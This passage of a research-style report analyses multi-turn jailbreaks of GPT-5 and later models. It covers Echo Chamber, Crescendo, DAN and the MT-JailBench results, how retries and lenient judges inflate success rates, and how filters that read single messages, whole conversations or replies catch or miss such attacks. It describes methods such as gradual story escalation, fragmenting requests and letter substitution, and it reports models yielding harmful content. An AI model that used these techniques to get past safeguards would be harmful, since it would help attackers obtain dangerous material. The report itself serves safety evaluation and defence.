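NBC News also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten answers about biological weapons from the larger open model. Individual steps often looked correct but seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together as complete instructions. So a reply can count as a successful jailbreak and still be of limited use to an attacker.

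The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the US reference models responded to 8% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model. GPT-5 was one of four US models in the evaluation, but the 8% is a figure for the group, so GPT-5's own rate could have been higher or lower. CAISI has no product to sell, but it has a political stake, since the commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates".

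The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 replies (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%). A gap of 11 replies out of 120 could easily be chance. The models differed much more clearly in how often they encouraged the user to continue the conversation, which GPT-5 did in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. A model that routinely offers to go on might also make a multi-turn attack easier, because the user can just accept, but the group did not test this.

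### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between NeuralTrust's results and the claims by OpenAI and Microsoft arises because they concern different models. The two companies' strongest claims are about gpt-5-thinking. NeuralTrust attacked the chat model, for which OpenAI had reported a failure rate on illicit requests 13 times as high.

The two sides also measured different things. OpenAI reported how often its models fail, while NeuralTrust and Tenable reported that a model had failed at least once. Even a fairly low failure rate makes the second result likely if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that gpt-5-main fails in 6.6% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is then

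*1 − 0.934¹⁰ ≈ 0.49*

or about 49%. For gpt-5-thinking, with a failure rate of 0.5%, it is about 5%. An attacker would need about ten attempts for an even chance against the fast model, and nearly 140 against the reasoning model. A company that spent an afternoon on gpt-5-chat could therefore quite easily have come away with a jailbreak, even if OpenAI's figures were exactly right.

SPLX's scores are harder to explain this way. A safety score of 13.57 without a system prompt seems to mean that the model failed most of the tests, rather than once in many tries. SPLX may have chosen harder attacks or graded replies more strictly, but its post does not give enough detail to tell.

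The 49% figure also assumes that the ten attempts are independent. The 6.6% is an average over many requests and jailbreaks, and some combinations may work every time while others never do. In that extreme case, an attacker who picked one combination at random and repeated it ten times would still have only a 6.6% chance of success. The true figure for someone who repeats a fixed attack is between 6.6% and 49%. An attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the approach may do considerably better than 49%. NeuralTrust had worked this way against Grok-4.

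## Later tests of the attack and of filters that read one message at a time

### NeuralTrust's automated test

In January 2026, NeuralTrust published a larger test of Echo Chamber by Alobaid and colleagues, which reported a success rate for each model. The only co-author from outside the company was Carlos Castillo, of the Catalan research institution ICREA and Pompeu Fabra University. The twelve tasks, three each on violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation, came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as the attacker and wrote each message in response to the target's last reply. It also served as two judges, one deciding whether the final reply achieved the goal and the other comparing the reply with written descriptions of a success and a failure. The researchers then reviewed the most successful prompts by hand.

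All seven models refused the requests when asked directly, a comparison that the GPT-5 post had left out. Echo Chamber then succeeded in 45.0% of runs and Crescendo in 28.6%. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak that fits in one message, succeeded in 9.5%. The published percentages match these counts, if each attack had one run per task:

| Model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
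| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 11 (72.7%) | 4 of 12 (33.3%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 6 of 12 (50.0%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 12 (50.0%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 4 of 12 (33.3%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 0 of 12 |
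| GPT-5 nano | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 0 of 12 |

Echo Chamber has four fewer results than the other attacks, and the paper does not explain why. If the four missing results were all failures, its overall rate would be 42.9%, so they hardly affect the comparison.

The GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano rates are based on two successes each, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 52% for mini and 2% to 48% for nano. Both are small reasoning models. The automated test did not include the full-size GPT-5 or gpt-5-chat, the model in the August 2025 report, so it cannot provide the success rate missing from that report.

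The newer models seem to have resisted Echo Chamber better. It succeeded in 4 of 23 runs against the two GPT-5 models and in 12 of 23 against the two GPT-4.1 models. If both generations were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Echo Chamber also lost its lead over Crescendo on the GPT-5 models, where Crescendo succeeded in 5 of 24 runs.

The attack succeeded against all seven models on one task, designing a weapon for assassinating a prominent person, so this task accounts for one of the two successes against each GPT-5 model. The task is loosely worded, and a judge could accept a fairly vague design. The task closest to making a Molotov cocktail is to give detailed instructions for a bomb. The percentages imply that the attack failed on it against GPT-5 nano and that the result for GPT-5 mini is one of the four missing results.

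Alobaid and colleagues also attacked five models by hand, again not including GPT-5. On each model they tried three tasks, including the Molotov cocktail, with up to four attempts per task. They succeeded in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. If the four attempts were independent, a success rate of about 49% per attempt would be enough to produce that result. In most attempts they also edited and resubmitted messages that the model had rejected, so a single attempt could contain several refusals. The one failure was the Molotov cocktail on GPT-4.1, which they attribute to moderation.

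### Retries and judges

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts after a failure. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule requiring three judges to agree that the attack had succeeded.

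Echo Chamber was not among the five attacks, but Crescendo was. The success rates against GPT-5, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Original settings | Fewer exchanges | Three judges agree | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
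| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

The success rate of Chain of Attack, which keeps backtracking until a conversation moves towards its goal, drops from 81.1% to 11.3%. Foot-in-the-Door, which builds up from small requests, loses most of its successes when they no longer depend only on its own lenient judge. Crescendo looks like the weakest attack under the original settings but is the second strongest when both limits apply. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret if it is published without its retry limit and judge, and a ranking of attacks tested under different rules is even harder to interpret.

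Under the strictest conditions, Crescendo still succeeded much less often against GPT-5 (18.3% of cases) than against GPT-4o (67.3%). SPLX had ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5 in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues caution that results for commercial models may reflect the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself.

NeuralTrust's January test used the same judges for Echo Chamber and Crescendo. But one model was both attacker and judge, and the written standard for success could be lenient. In the paper's example, a reply about a Molotov cocktail succeeds if it contains "the ingredients and/or instructions", so a list of ingredients would be enough. The paper does not state the maximum number of turns. The 45.0% is a reasonable estimate of what NeuralTrust's tool achieved on these twelve tasks, but a different judge could easily have produced a different figure.

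MT-JailBench also casts some doubt on how much changing the story helps. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming, which prepares a list of different strategies, with repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, which differed only because of randomness in the model writing the messages. After enough runs, the two reached similar success rates. When NeuralTrust's method changes a stalled story's stakes or point of view, part of the benefit may come from trying again.

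### What a single-turn filter misses

NeuralTrust's main conclusion from the GPT-5 case concerned filters that check messages in isolation. The difference between such a filter and the model is easy to write down. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the model's reply at turn *t* is

*rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)*

where *M* is the model, *qₜ* is the user's newest message and *Hₜ₋₁* is the conversation before it. A single-turn filter receives only *qₜ*.

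Suppose that a filter rates risk from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. The scores here are invented:

| What the filter receives | Risk score |
|---|---|
| First message alone: sets a dangerous scene in a story | 0.2 |
| Second message alone: asks for a longer version | 0.1 |
| Third message alone: asks how the characters manage it | 0.3 |
| All three messages with the model's replies | 0.8 |

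A single-turn filter lets all three messages through, but a filter that receives the whole conversation blocks the third because it can link the word "it" to the dangerous object in the first scene.

In its June 2025 post, NeuralTrust proposed auditing the conversation history, adding up risk over several turns, and detecting messages that refer indirectly to earlier material. Each would help against Echo Chamber but would also produce false alarms on ordinary fiction.

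Adding up the three messages' scores gives 0.6, enough to block the attack. But a novelist who sends ten messages that score 0.1 each reaches 1.0 and gets blocked too. Averaging the scores would let the novelist through, at 0.1, but also the attack, at 0.2. Indirect reference is an even weaker signal on its own, because people editing a text with a chatbot often ask it to expand the second paragraph or continue from the last scene.

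Auditing the whole history is the most promising of the three, because the filter can detect where the story is going. It still has to distinguish a thriller with a convincing bomb scene from instructions presented as a story, which GPT-5 itself reportedly failed to do. A separate filter trained only for that task may do better, but the longer input alone does not guarantee it.

The January paper adds more general remedies: removing harmful material from training data, red teaming with multi-turn attacks, and placing guardrails on input and output. Alobaid and colleagues concede that full coverage is difficult, especially for misinformation, and that attackers can evade filters by replacing letters with symbols. They did not test any of these defences against Echo Chamber, so the paper does not show how much protection a conversation-level filter would give or how many harmless conversations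 it would interrupt.

### Checking the reply instead

Checking the model's replies avoids much of this problem, because the forbidden content has to appear in a reply before the user can read it, however gradually the user built up the request. The GPT-5 case therefore does not by itself show that monitoring whole conversations is necessary.

An attacker can try to get around an output check by spreading the content over several replies, none of which is dangerous alone. The January paper cites attacks of this kind, including Jigsaw Puzzles, which break a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments. To detect them, the filter also needs the earlier replies. In other cases, the reply would be safe to give to almost anyone, and the danger lies in the user's purpose. For example, someone who earlier wrote about wanting to hurt a neighbour might later ask what time people usually leave for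 work. A filter would need the earlier message to detect the danger in answering.

OpenAI now tests for situations like this using difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Typically, no single message reveals a harmful intent, but the conversation as a whole can. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of these tests. OpenAI also ran them with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

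OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives detection rates for a system that checks both prompts and replies. The system keeps the two-stage design of gpt-5-thinking's biology monitor, in which a topic classifier is followed by a model that judges the reply, and also covers cyberattacks. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, additional classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a warning sign, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has examined it.

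OpenAI measured recall, the share of dangerous examples that the system flagged, on a deliberately difficult set:

| Subject | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Recall was slightly higher for replies than for prompts in both subjects. In cybersecurity, checking both raised recall by less than one percentage point over checking replies alone. These results fit the argument for checking outputs, but they do not compare filters with and without the conversation history. Molotov cocktails would probably fall outside both subjects, so the table does not show whether the system would have stopped NeuralTrust's conversation.

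OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate alongside these figures, and recall means little without one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of every million conversations are dangerous and a filter catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A developer could accept that many false alarms if a flag only triggered a closer look, as in OpenAI's two-stage design, but not if every flag ended a conversation.

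OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When OpenAI tightened the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6, it gave users a way to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It has also given its monitoring more context for users it considered high-risk. Restricting the broader monitoring to a small group is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it would not help against a first-time attacker with an ordinary account.

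### OpenAI's later jailbreak tests

When OpenAI updated the GPT-5 chat model in October 2025, it published new StrongReject scores but no multi-turn jailbreak test. It reported that the failure rate on violence fell from 5.8% to 3.2%. As before, the StrongReject test used jailbreaks fixed in advance.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* replaced StrongReject with a harder test in which attackers "probe, adapt, and escalate" over a conversation, which is much closer to what NeuralTrust and Tenable had done. On it, GPT-5.2 Thinking did far better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

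In *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025), Promptfoo, an outside company that makes red-teaming software, reported success rates of 4.3% for plain requests, 61.0% for single-message jailbreaks and 78.5% for multi-turn ones. The weakest categories included impersonation, sexual content and harassment, so much of the 78.5% may concern milder material than weapons. Most of the increase over plain requests appeared with single-message jailbreaks, where a filter that reads whole conversations would have had no extra history to use.

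The successors of the chat model NeuralTrust attacked did not improve steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on the multi-turn jailbreak test. OpenAI calls the result "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test. On OpenAI's set of difficult conversations about violent illicit behaviour, the same two models scored 0.934 and 0.925, with no significant difference. If the regression is real, that set alone would not have revealed it.

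GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the July models, performed about as well on the multi-turn test as GPT-5.5 Thinking. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training. This is better evidence of resistance than a high score on familiar attacks, because the model could not have learned to recognise these attackers during training.

The scoring rule also addresses the problem of counting a single successful attack, because OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* allowed attempts. If NeuralTrust had reported its result this way, readers could have compared it with OpenAI's.

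OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone, without the filters used with it in ChatGPT. The tests show whether training has made the model harder to mislead, but not whether a filter would have stopped the attacks that worked.

### How long safeguards hold

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models together with their filters and has measured how long its experts need to break them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that, on the same unnamed model, the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other harmful content. A universal jailbreak works for many requests, so it is harder to find than a way to get one forbidden reply.

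Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training on a narrow set of subjects. More capable models were only slightly more robust in a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan. In another comparison, one model took ten minutes to break, and a model released six months later took more than seven hours. He calls time a rough measure, and it depends on what the attackers already know. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already had.

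A Molotov cocktail belongs with the subjects that took ten minutes. The gap between the two figures suggests that developers can make jailbreaks take much longer when they decide a subject is worth the effort.

The institute had jailbroken every model it tested, and even the heavily protected subjects remained vulnerable. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually.

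The institute also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before its release in July 2026. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported attacks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.
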